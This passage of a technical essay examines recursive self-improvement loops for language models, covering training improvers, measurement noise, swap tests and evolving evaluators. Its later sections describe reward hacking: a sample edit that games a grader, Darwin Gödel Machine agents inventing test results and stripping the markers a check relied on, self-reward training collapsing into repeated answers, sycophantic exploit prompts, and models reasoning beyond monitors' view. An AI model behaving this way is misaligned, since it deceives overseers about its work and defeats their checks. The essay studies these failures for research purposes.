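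These systems mostly search with frozen weights. A language model proposes changes, tests determine which ones are kept, and the system stores what it has learned as text or code. The model itself gets no better at proposing changes, however long the search runs.

| System | What changes the improver | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Self-Evolve | GRPO-style training of its weights | The training algorithm and the improver's instructions |
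| Meta-TTL | A separate model that rewrites its instructions | All weights and the separate model's procedure |
| MetaSkill-Evolve | The improver itself, every few rounds | All weights and the five-part structure |
| Hyperagents | The improver itself, in any round | All weights, the evaluator and the choice of parents |
| Meta^n | Nothing | All weights and the procedure that writes layers |

Training might get AI agents to try new approaches more often, which better instructions have not done. Turing Post describes a study in which agents trained other models in a total of 5,111 runs. The agents were good at tuning and repairing a training plan, but tried a different one in only about 2% of cases. Giving them memory, human guidance or more compute did not solve the problem.

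A developer could use reinforcement learning to train changes to the improver by adding another meta-environment, one level higher. The state would be the improver's current instructions, the solver's strategy and a record of recent edits with their effects. The action would be a new set of instructions for the improver. The reward would be the average gain from the edits that the improver then writes, which Wang and colleagues call meta-productivity. GRPO could sample eight sets of instructions and compare them as usual. GRPO itself would stay fixed, so the top-level improvement procedure would still be outside the model.

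The eight sets would have to start with the same solver, because gaining 10 points is easier from 50% than from 85%. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by splitting one system into two copies. In the next cycle, the copy with the original improver gained 4.9 points and the copy with a revised improver gained 7.2.

Whether the reward is average gain or imp@k would affect what the model learns. If an improver writes 49 harmful edits and one excellent one, its imp@50 can be high while its average gain is negative. Rewarding imp@k encourages bold and varied edits, which suits a system that tests every edit before using it. Average gain is safer if the solver will use each edit straight away.

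### Why the reward gets slower and noisier

Each level multiplies the work needed to compute a reward. One step of In-context Training, with batches of five tasks, needs 640 solver episodes to score 128 edits. If the model instead wrote 128 sets of instructions for the improver, and the developer judged each set by ten edits, the step would need 6,400 episodes. Using imp@50 as the reward would be impractical. In the mathematics-grading experiment, a single value of imp@50 could require up to 10,000 answers, because each of the 50 solvers could be tested on 100 training and 100 validation problems. A step with 128 such values would need up to about 1.3 million answers.

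Much of this work also has to happen in order. The improver can't write its second edit until the solver has tried the first. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* tested each new improvement method with two complete runs of two generations each before the system could decide whether to keep the method.

The reward gets noisier mainly because the differences worth detecting get smaller. Suppose one edit to the algebra instructions raises the solver's success rate by 10 points more than another. With success rates near 50%, that difference equals two standard errors at about 200 answers per edit, or 400 in total.

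Now suppose the developer is comparing two sets of instructions for the improver, whose edits gain 10 and 12 points on average. Individual edits vary around those averages, say with a standard deviation of 5 points. Scoring each edit on 50 problems adds a chance error of about 7 points. The variance of one edit's measured gain is then about 25 + 50 = 75, and the difference between two averages of m edits has a standard error of

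√(2 × 75 / m)

The 2-point difference equals two standard errors when m is 150, which requires 300 edits and 15,000 solver answers, compared with 400 answers one level down. Scoring each edit on only ten problems would reduce the total to 11,000 answers but require 1,100 edits from the improver. GRPO doesn't need every comparison to be this clear, because it averages over many updates, but noisier rewards still require more samples.

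Lou and colleagues directly compared training an improver's weights with searching for better instructions. The improver was Qwen3-4B and the solver was Gemini 3 Flash. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last row comes from their main experiment.

| How the improver learned | Training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.146 | 0.168 |
| GRPO, 1,920 rollouts | 0.150 | 0.174 |
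| Search for instructions, 350 rollouts | 0.164 | 0.232 |
| No improver: the solver's prompt never changes | 0.195 | 0.228 |

GRPO made almost no difference, while the search did better with less than a fifth of the rollouts. But there were only three training games, whereas Learning to Self-Evolve scored roughly 64,000 edits to train an improver of the same size. The result favours search when data is scarce, and it doesn't show what longer training would achieve. The last row suggests that a weak improver can do harm, since on the training games the much stronger solver did best when Qwen3-4B left its prompt unchanged.

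A developer could combine the two methods and avoid the rewards that take the most compute to calculate. Reinforcement learning would train the improver's weights on single edits, which take relatively little compute to score. A slower search would test changes to the improver's instructions once every few hundred training steps.

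## Testing whether the gains compound

The algebra solver's score can climb from 3 to 8 over fifty rounds even if the improver never changes, so the climb alone doesn't show that the system is getting better at improving itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates several claims that researchers tend to treat as one. This table adapts its scheme.

| Finding | Experiment that would show it | Result that falls short |
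|---|---|---|
| A better strategy | Run the solver with the old and new strategies on problems that played no part in choosing edits | A higher score on the problems used to choose edits |
| A better improver | Give an earlier and a later improver the same starting strategy and the same budget, then compare the strategies they produce | A better solver, or an improver that is able to edit itself |
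| Gains over many rounds | Score the strategy from every round on one fresh test set, and repeat the whole loop several times | A higher final score, which may all come from round one |
| An improver that gets better at improving | Compare several generations of improver in this way, where each one produced the next | One comparison between two improvers |

A better improver doesn't always produce gains over many rounds. A revised improver can beat the original in a fair comparison even though the solver's score has stopped rising.

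Chen, Zhu and Zheng call the comparison between improvers a swap test. Every improver starts from the same place, because gains are harder to make from a high score:

| Improver | Starting score | Score after ten rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| First revision | 30 | 56 | 26 |
| Second revision | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Here each improver makes larger gains than the one before, so the gains compound. But the step from one improver to the next has shrunk from 6 points to 4, so progress is slowing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use "compounding" only when these steps grow. Anyone who claims acceleration should have to show that the steps are growing.

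It would take a lot of data. On the assumptions used earlier, detecting a 2-point difference between two improvers' average gains per edit takes about 15,000 solver answers. To detect a 2-point change in the step, a developer has to estimate

g₂ − 2g₁ + g₀

where g₀, g₁ and g₂ are the three improvers' average gains. The variance of this quantity is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 times that of a single average, compared with 2 times for a simple difference. Each improver therefore needs three times as many edits, and there are three improvers instead of two, which brings the total to about 67,500 answers.

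### What researchers have tested

Chen, Zhu and Zheng coded 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these 90, 60% tested on tasks not used in selection, and 22% tested two or more reruns of the whole loop. Twenty-six studies claimed to produce a better improver, but only four compared an earlier improver with a later one, giving both the same starting point and budget.

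Another 19 made some related comparison. One option is to freeze the improver for a whole run, as one version of Hyperagents did. This is a useful control, but the runs with and without a frozen improver soon work on different strategies, so it doesn't isolate the improver's skill. The imp@k measurements in Hyperagents are closer to a swap test. Zhang and colleagues also found that improvers from earlier runs progressed faster on a new task. They present this as support for possible compounding, though it covers only one step.

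*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a direct swap test, which it calls an ignition test. An agent designed by people had improved a research agent over 50 steps. The researchers then had each of these two agents drive new 50-step runs from the same starting agent. After three runs with each, the improved agent was not obviously worse at driving the process, but the researchers could not say that it was better.

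*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether an improver can learn from its own experience. Hu started with Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), in which a model keeps a playbook of advice for an agent, and gave that model its own memory, which lasted from one task to the next. Neither of the two versions Hu tested reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld. With a smaller model, the version with memory wrote a much longer playbook and did worse.

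In the thesis, Hu also tested ordinary ACE on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied set of tool-use tasks, and found no consistent benefit. An audit of 74 tasks, which Hu chose because agents often failed them, found problems with the benchmark itself in all 74 but supported evidence of agent mistakes in only 35. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the audit can't be used to estimate the benchmark's overall error rate. Still, an improver that reads such failures may write rules to fix mistakes the solver never made.

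Gains over several rounds are easier to find. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained a food-delivery company's customer-service model on its own mistakes. Over five rounds, the share of conversations that an inspection process judged to be failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. Accuracy in a simulation rose less, from 93.0% to 94.1%. However, a separate frontier model did the inspection and wrote the repairs. The researchers did not test whether the process for improving the customer-service model also got better.

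### RLPE: training a better improver

RLPE, the October 2026 method from Singhal and colleagues, provides good evidence that training can produce a better improver. The improver, Qwen3.5-9B, reads ten records of a separate solver model, gpt-oss-20b, attempting problems under a minimal prompt. Each record contains the question, the solver's reasoning and reply, the grade and the correct answer. The improver then writes one prompt for the whole benchmark. It is trained with GRPO, and its reward is the solver's accuracy, with a small penalty if the prompt is unreadable.

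To find the training questions on which prompting makes a difference, Singhal and colleagues ran each question five or six times with prompts known to work well, and again with prompts known to work badly. They kept a question q only if

p_high(q) > p_low(q)

where p_high and p_low are the solver's success rates with the good and bad prompts. On some benchmarks this removed up to half the questions. The filter is rough. If the solver has a 50% chance of answering a question whatever the prompt, the question still passes by luck almost 40% of the time. The researchers left the test questions unfiltered, so this affects the efficiency of training more than the fairness of the results.

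They trained a separate improver for each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied reasoning problems) and PlanBench (plans for stacking blocks). The table shows the solver's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten prompts from each improver.

| Who writes the prompt | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (minimal prompt) | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 |
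| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained with RLPE | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 |

Training more than doubled the improver's gain on every benchmark, and on two of them a small model beat much larger ones. The PlanBench results depend on the scoring rule. During training, any valid plan counted, and the frontier models' instructions took advantage of this by having the solver take every stack apart first, which is easy to get right but wastes moves. For testing, the researchers then switched to a rule that accepts only the shortest plans. Under the original rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would have led the trained improver by about 4 points instead of trailing by 3.

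The skill transferred unevenly to unfamiliar solvers. On Enigmata, the trained improver's prompts raised the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a larger model in the same family, by 12.3 points and GPT-5 nano by 1.2. They lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 nano by 2.7 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.7 and Gemma 4 26B by 3.4.

### Revising its own prompts

Singhal and colleagues then tested revision. In one experiment, every improver revised the same ten prompts once, all written by the untrained 9B model, so the comparison between improvers is fair. The trained improver raised the solver's accuracy on Enigmata by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 for Claude Opus 5. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the gain was 4.7 points, about the same as with the frontier models, compared with 1.3 for the untrained model.

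In another experiment, each model revised its own prompts. Nearly all the gains were under 3 points. The exception was the untrained model on PlanBench, which improved its weak prompts by about 9 points.

This contrast matters for compounding because an improver in a loop has to build on its own work. The contrast may arise because the trained improver's prompts are already so good that they leave little room for improvement, or because the improver fails to recognise its own mistakes.

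The scores give some support to the first explanation. The untrained model's Enigmata prompts scored 40.3%, so the 9.6-point gain from revision brought them to 49.9%, slightly below the 51.6% that the trained improver reached by writing from scratch. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the revised prompts reached 24.4%, compared with 27.5% for prompts it wrote from scratch. The improver may therefore write prompts at a certain level of quality and raise weaker prompts towards that level when it revises them, in which case the 9.6-point gain mostly reflects how weak the starting prompts were.

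But lack of room can't explain the frontier models' results. Claude Opus 5's own Enigmata prompts scored 41.4%, and the trained improver's scores show that at least 10 more points were available, but Claude gained less than 3. Difficulty spotting its own errors is also a weak explanation, since Claude gained only 2.0 points when it revised another model's prompts. It may not be good at revising prompts for this solver.

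The results don't show which of the two explanations applies to the trained improver. Its training also included no revision, so it may never have learned to make a small change to a good prompt. A developer could separate these possibilities by training two improvers from different random seeds and having them exchange prompts of equal quality. If each improves the other's prompts more than its own, the problem is blindness. If neither improves either set, there is probably little room left for improvement, or both lack the skill. Training them on revision as well would help distinguish the last two possibilities.

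### The best of 25 rounds

Reporting the best of several rounds inflates a gain, as with In-context Training's best of ten prompts, and more rounds make it worse. Take a test like the one in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, with eight answers to each of 50 problems and the best of 25 rounds reported. Suppose the solver's true accuracy is 62% and no edit changes it. Each round's score then has a standard error of at most

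√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400) ≈ 0.0243

or 2.4 points. The highest of 25 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean. The best round would therefore look up to

1.97 × 2.43 ≈ 4.8 points

better than the starting prompt, with no real change.

This calculation assumes that the 25 scores have independent errors and that all 25 strategies are equally good. It also treats every problem as equally hard, which maximizes the noise. If the solver succeeds 90% of the time on half the problems and 34% on the other half, the average is still 62%, but the standard error falls to 2.0 points and the overstatement to 3.9. Harmful edits also reduce the overstatement, because they are unlikely to get the highest score. If only five of the 25 strategies are as good as the starting prompt, the highest score among those five is about 2.8 points too high.

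The calculation is too optimistic in another way, because it accounts only for luck in answering these 50 problems. A search will also favour strategies that really do suit those 50 but help less on others, and more answers per problem won't remove that bias. Averaging over several databases won't remove it either if the report takes the best round on each one, since each of those scores is too high.

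The starting prompt is scored only once, so it has no such advantage. The untrained improver's 5-point gain in *Learning to Self-Evolve* is barely more than luck could produce under the worst assumptions. Comparisons between methods are less distorted, because each method reports its best of 25 and most of the overstatement cancels. This makes the trained improver's 5.1-point lead over the untrained one more trustworthy. The cancellation isn't exact, though. If all of the trained improver's edits were harmless and only five of the untrained improver's were, the trained one would have more chances to be lucky, which would add about 2 points to its lead.

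### Selection in real loops

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect by scoring strategies on 600 problems that the loop never used. In each round, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. When the loop used 16 problems to choose edits, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those problems than on the 600. With 256 problems, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

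The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and the task. The loops were therefore using a noisy test to choose among mostly harmful edits. Stricter rules for accepting an edit did not reliably help over whole runs.

Reusing the same problems can also make a loop stall. Suppose the current instructions have a true accuracy of 60% but scored 66% by luck. A new version with a true accuracy of 63% will usually lose to them, so progress stops as if no better strategy existed. Hu and Tang call this mechanism lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it. In one setting, they drew new problems each round, and the final gain was no larger.

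A developer can estimate in advance how large a gain luck alone might produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* includes this calculation for its GEPA runs. With three candidates and 100 MATH problems, luck would give a median gain of 1.9 points, and a gain above 4.9 points only one time in twenty. The actual gain was 6.0 points, so it was probably real. The gain on separate test problems was smaller, at 4.4 points.

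### Different benchmarks, different winners

Even a real gain may depend on the benchmark. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* compares its method, RSEA, with others using the same model and a similar budget. RSEA rewrites a strategy, a list of skills and a playbook. It keeps the version that did best on held-out tasks, provided that version beat an agent with no added text. In the table, ReAct is the basic agent with no added text. WebShop figures are average scores out of 100, and all others are percentages.

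| Method | ALFWorld | GAIA | τ-bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 64.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 42.9 |
| GEPA | 63.9 | – | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 65.4 | – | 51.7 | 46.0 |
| ACE | 66.9 | – | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 70.7 | – | 36.7 | 13.6 |
| RSEA | 69.3 | 13.3 | 40.0 | 43.7 |

No method scored highest on every benchmark. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes during use without a held-out check, had the highest score on ALFWorld and by far the lowest on WebShop, so testing on ALFWorld alone would have made it look like the best method.

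On WebShop, the held-out check rejected every edit, so RSEA ran with no added text and was the same agent as ReAct. The 0.8-point difference between them is therefore noise, and other differences of about that size in the column could be noise too.

The researchers claim that RSEA is never significantly worse than ReAct, but the tests outside ALFWorld had only 30 to 100 tasks and could easily miss a moderate loss. They also ran RSEA on ALFWorld without the held-out check. The resulting strategy scored 100% on the tasks used to choose it but only 66.7% on the test, where the version with the check scored 67.3%. In this case the check hardly changed the quality of the strategy and mainly prevented an inflated report of progress.

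### Different runs, different orders

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments that researchers usually run once. They tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, two methods in which an agent writes lessons after each task and consults them later. The agent, GPT-5-mini, worked through web-browsing tasks three times under each condition.

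On 180 tasks involving the GitLab website, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across all websites and both methods, the standard deviation between runs rose with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. About half would rise by chance, and each standard deviation comes from only three runs, so the evidence for greater variability is moderate. Memory could increase variability because a chance result in an early task can be stored and affect every later task.

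In one example, a map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with a formula for points on a sphere. This occasionally gave the right answer. The agent saved the method as a lesson, and the earlier in a run it saved the lesson, the more often it used the formula afterwards.

The order of the tasks mattered more. In the default order, ReasoningBank raised success on WebArena, a collection of browsing tasks, from 54.8% to 56.3%, which was not statistically significant. That order starts with easier tasks, so the agent collects lessons from successes before it meets hard problems. With the tasks shuffled, the agent did about 4.5 points worse than with no memory. Giving the model that writes the lessons more information, including the marking criteria, recovered 31% of the loss.

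### Gains that level off

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qi, Baby and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B for several rounds on its own judgement of its answers. The model practised on logic puzzles about two or three people, some of whom always lie while the others always tell the truth, and was tested on puzzles with up to eight people. Its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% over three rounds, so the gains shrank from 9.7 points to 2.6 and then 0.8.

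Even the last of these may be too high, because the researchers tried four thresholds in each round for how confident the model had to be in its judgements, and these figures are the best of the four. Average accuracy across the thresholds was 39.6%, 42.2% and 42.4% in the three rounds, so the third round added almost nothing.

The model could still improve. When the researchers replaced the second round of self-judgement with one that used the true answers, accuracy reached 53.2%. A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, did better with its own feedback. It revised its answers after criticising them, and its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8% in one round, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers.

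Training on self-judged answers also improved the model's first attempts much more than its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts. This suggests that the model mostly learned to favour solutions it could already find. The experiments changed the model's weights rather than a written strategy, so an improver that edits instructions might level off at a different point. But they show why a developer should plot the score for every round. Nearly three-quarters of the 13-point gain came from the first round, which can't be seen from the total alone.

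### Controls for an experiment on compounding

- Keep a fresh test set that plays no part in writing, scoring or choosing edits, and score both the first and the last strategy on it. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh problems remove the average bias but leave a single estimate off by about 6 points. With the most variable results they measured, about 500 problems would bring the standard error down to 2 points.
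- Give every method equal compute, counting failed edits, scoring and any training of the improver. The comparison should include a fixed improver that makes the same number of edits, and a solver that spends the same compute on extra attempts at each problem.
- Run the loop with null edits, such as rewordings that leave the meaning unchanged, and report the best round as usual. The gain from these edits shows how much of the real loop's gain could be luck.
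- Repeat the whole loop from the same start, shuffling the order of the tasks. Retesting one finished strategy doesn't count as a repeat. If runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, three runs of each method give a standard error of about 2.4 points for the difference between them.
- Swap improvers from different generations, and start them from both weak and strong strategies, because an improver that is good at fixing bad instructions may be useless on good ones. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a further control for improvers that revise themselves. The improver writes one revision with the knowledge it has gained and another with that knowledge frozen. The revision that uses the new knowledge has to beat both the other revision and the improver that wrote it.

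## Keeping the standard of success outside the model's reach

These controls all assume that a higher score means better problem-solving, which can be false even if the improver never changes the scoring. Suppose the program that marks the algebra problems only checks whether the correct solutions appear somewhere in the solver's last line. The improver might then write, "End by listing every whole number from −20 to 20 as a possible solution." The score would rise to ten out of ten on fresh problems as well as old ones, because the same program marks them all.

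This edit also lasts. The next record contains ten successes, so the improver has no failures to learn from. If a later edit tells the solver to list only solutions it has checked, the score drops from ten to eight and the loop rejects the edit.

A model can most easily get a false score by editing the marking rules, which is the case behind the second question of Generalized Agent Iteration. It can also exploit flaws in rules it cannot change, as with the list of numbers or a reward that counts only gains. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such exploitation as routine in current models, which write expected test outputs into their programs, train on the test set or play down problems in their work.

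In the Darwin Gödel Machine, some coding agents invented the results of tests they never ran, and the developers asked the system to fix this. The developers' check for invented results looked for markers in the agents' logs. One agent's edit removed the markers, so the check could no longer detect invented results. The edit changed the logs that the scoring code received, but not the scoring code itself.

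### When the model marks its own answers

Removing the outside standard altogether can work surprisingly well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems without an answer key. The model attempted each problem 32 times, and its most common answer served as the key. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 otherwise.

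When a model's attempts at a problem are rewarded for matching the most common answer, training makes that answer more common, which helps as long as it is usually right. For example, if 20 of 32 attempts to solve x² = 5x give both solutions and 12 leave out x = 0, the rewards are the same as an answer key would give. If only 12 are right and the other 20 make the same mistake, the wrong attempts are rewarded and the right ones are not.

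The researchers trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on three competitions that were not in the training data. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. When trained on MATH or past AIME competitions, it roughly matched a model trained on true answers. When trained on the 17,398 problems of DAPO, it reached about 75% of the accuracy achieved by training on true answers.

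On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed as the self-assigned reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. When all 32 attempts agree, all 32 earn the full reward, so this behavior maximizes the reward. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar collapse.

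Judged by the reward alone, the collapse would have looked like a breakthrough. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known correct answers is enough to show when to stop training, which preserves the early gains. The method therefore still depends on an outside standard, although it reduces the number of correct answers a developer needs.

Self-judgement doesn't always lead to collapse. The Gemma model that Qi and colleagues trained on its own judgements levelled off after three rounds, although three rounds may be too few to rule out a later collapse. An improver that edits instructions could fail much faster. If it were rewarded for how often the solver's answers agreed with each other, the instruction "Answer 0 to every question" would earn the maximum reward in the first round.

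When questions have no right answers and the model sets its own reward, training has no fixed direction, and chance differences between runs can grow large. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had the small model Qwen3.5-2B answer questions about itself and moral dilemmas, then choose its own reward from 0 to 9. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they ended up very different from one another. In some, the model claimed to have feelings. In one, it learned to announce that its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project.

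### The ceiling of a fixed standard

A fixed evaluator avoids this drift and makes scores from round 4 and round 40 comparable. But improvement stalls once the system has learned everything the evaluator can distinguish. "The test does not merely measure progress, it defines it", the computer scientist Alex Iacob says in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the University of Cambridge's July 2026 account of its research.

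In algebra, a developer can give a model more room to improve by setting harder equations, without changing the marking rule. But no program can decide whether a research paper is good, so the developer has to use another model as the judge. If that judge is mediocre, the model being trained learns to write papers that meet a mediocre standard.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the judge improve too. Their system searches over programs that each contain agents for doing tasks, evaluators and an improver that can edit both. It works as follows:

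1. The system freezes one evaluator, which scores every agent during a stretch of the search called an epoch.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces new versions of the evaluator and tests them on examples with known verdicts, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new version replaces the frozen evaluator only if it scores higher on those examples. A tie keeps the old one.
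4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It rescores an old agent only when the search returns to it.

Step 4 matters because a 60% score from a lenient judge is not comparable to a 50% score from a strict one. In a control run that kept the old scores, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

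Step 3 compares versions using a low estimate of each one's true success rate, the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution, rather than the observed rate, so a new version can't win because of a few lucky verdicts. An evaluator that judges 8 of 10 examples correctly gets about 0.53, and one that judges 80 of 100 correctly gets about 0.73.

### What the Red Queen method achieved

The researchers compared their system with a version of Hyperagents with a more efficient search and a fixed evaluator. For paper writing, the table shows four AI reviewers and the percentage of papers each one accepted. The last column comes from a search that used about five times as much compute as the others.

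| Reviewer | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen, similar compute | Red Queen, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by people | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| From the original Hyperagents | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| From the fixed-evaluator system | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| From the Red Queen system | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The advantage does not come from the system's own reviewer, since the averages for the first two columns would still be 25.7% and 42.0% if that reviewer were excluded. But no person read the papers, and the four AI reviewers' acceptance rates for the same papers from the fixed-evaluator system ranged from 1% to 64%, so at least some of them must be poor judges. The results show that the papers became more acceptable to AI reviewers, but not whether they became better.

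For mathematical proofs, which system scored higher depended on the choice of graders. The Red Queen system's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a pipeline designed by people. But one of the three graders came from the Red Queen system itself, and without it the prover averaged 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08. These averages imply that the system's own grader gave its prover about 4.9 points, nearly a point more than the other two graders did. The standard errors are about 0.4, so none of these gaps is conclusive, but a developer should still leave a system's own evaluator out of the final test.

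Coding gives firmer evidence because programs can test the results. A later version of the paper adds an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the fixed-evaluator system. The fixed-evaluator system stopped finding better agents partway through its search, while the Red Queen system kept improving, as the argument about ceilings predicts. The lead may be only two tasks, because every score for the two systems is a multiple of 1/28 and the test could therefore have had as few as 28 tasks.

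The researchers also tried changing the tasks while keeping the standard of success fixed. The system wrote reward functions for training a simulated robot to walk, and the obstacle in the robot's path got larger each epoch. On a separate jumping test, all five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. When success can be measured reliably, making the tasks harder may be enough to get a stalled loop improving again.

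### What anchors a changing evaluator

The examples with known verdicts hold the Red Queen system in place, and it cannot edit them or the code that scores evaluators against them. Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on those examples. If each estimate of Q is within η of the truth, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If the estimates are accurate to within 3 points, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaces. If the system tests every candidate on all the examples, the estimation error η is zero and each replacement is an improvement.

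The guarantee covers only those examples, though, and the agents keep producing work unlike them. The fixed-evaluator system's reviewer was more accurate on the labelled papers than the final Red Queen reviewer, but it accepted AI-generated papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Ranking reviewers by this accuracy would have favoured the one that was too lenient towards AI-generated papers.

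To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-generated papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The final reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and kept 80% accuracy on the labelled papers. But this reward treats every collected paper as bad, including any that deserved acceptance. The final reviewer accepted only 32% of the labelled papers, although people had accepted half of them. Part of its standard now came from the researchers' assumption that the collected papers were bad, which no labelled example tested.

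Progress is still limited, but the limit now depends on how well the labelled examples distinguish good evaluators from better ones. People also have to keep adding examples of the new kinds of work that the agents produce. The researchers call the work preliminary and want longer searches to find out how far the method scales.

### Reading a strategy for signs of cheating

Written instructions are also readable, which helps people catch a false score. Anyone who reads "listing every whole number from −20 to 20" can see what is wrong with it.

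Researchers tested this advantage over trained weights with GEPA, the method that evolves a prompt by reflecting on failures. They built three tasks with rewards that a model could exploit:

- In multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint at a wrong answer, the reward favoured following the hint.
- In conversations about dubious ideas, the reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice before and correcting users who had not.
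- In a word game, the model criticised its own work before an AI grader judged it, so admitting a flaw could cost points.

For each task, they compared prompts written by GEPA with reinforcement-learning-trained models that exploited the reward about as often. Most of the GEPA prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the trick openly. One instructed the model to scan its memory of the user, then debunk or confirm the user's belief. The trained models mentioned their tricks less consistently in their written reasoning, and very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

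The researchers then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions from the prompts. This generally reduced cheating and improved performance on the real task, because the prompts also contained good advice.

The comparison favours prompts somewhat, because the researchers chose tasks on which a model can cheat without reasoning about it in writing. On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so some effective strategies may be hard to put into words, or GEPA may not find them. A prompt also shows only the behaviour it adds, not what the model already does. In an early version of the word game, the model already tended to leave out the self-criticism, so the prompt did not need to mention it. In a few cases, the cheating continued at a lower rate after the deletions, because harmless-looking phrases left in the prompt still encouraged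 it.

GEPA's prompt writer had no training in prompt writing, and a trained improver might be less open. The trained improver's reward depends on the solver's score, so training won't favor a frank instruction over a vague one that works as well. RLPE's small penalty for unreadable prompts encourages readability, but a readable prompt can still be misleading. Repeating the experiment with an improver trained by reinforcement learning for thousands of steps would be worthwhile.

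### When the written strategy is not what drives the answer

Reading a strategy is most useful if the solver follows it, and checking that usually means reading the solver's reasoning, which is getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

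One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model tested had exceeded 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate study, used a broader set of tasks and estimated roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The same group had earlier predicted that models would reach about 7 minutes by 2028.

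Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text, and developers train larger models in order to predict text better.

For the algebra solver, this means that a page of neat factoring doesn't prove that factoring produced the answer. The solver may have found the solutions another way and then written what the instruction asked for. An improver could likewise attach a sensible explanation to an edit that it chose for a different reason. (Most of the trained improvers described so far are small models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, which can presumably do much less without writing it down.)

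Even so, written strategies have the advantage that their effects can be tested directly. If the solver's weights are frozen, any lasting difference between its behaviour before and after an edit must come from the text of the edit. A developer can delete a line, run the solver on the same problems and see what changes, without relying on the solver's reasoning. This works only for behaviour that appears on those problems. It also works less well when training changes the weights and the prompt together, as in E-SPL, because training can build an instructed behaviour into the weights, where it can remain after the instruction is deleted.

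### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

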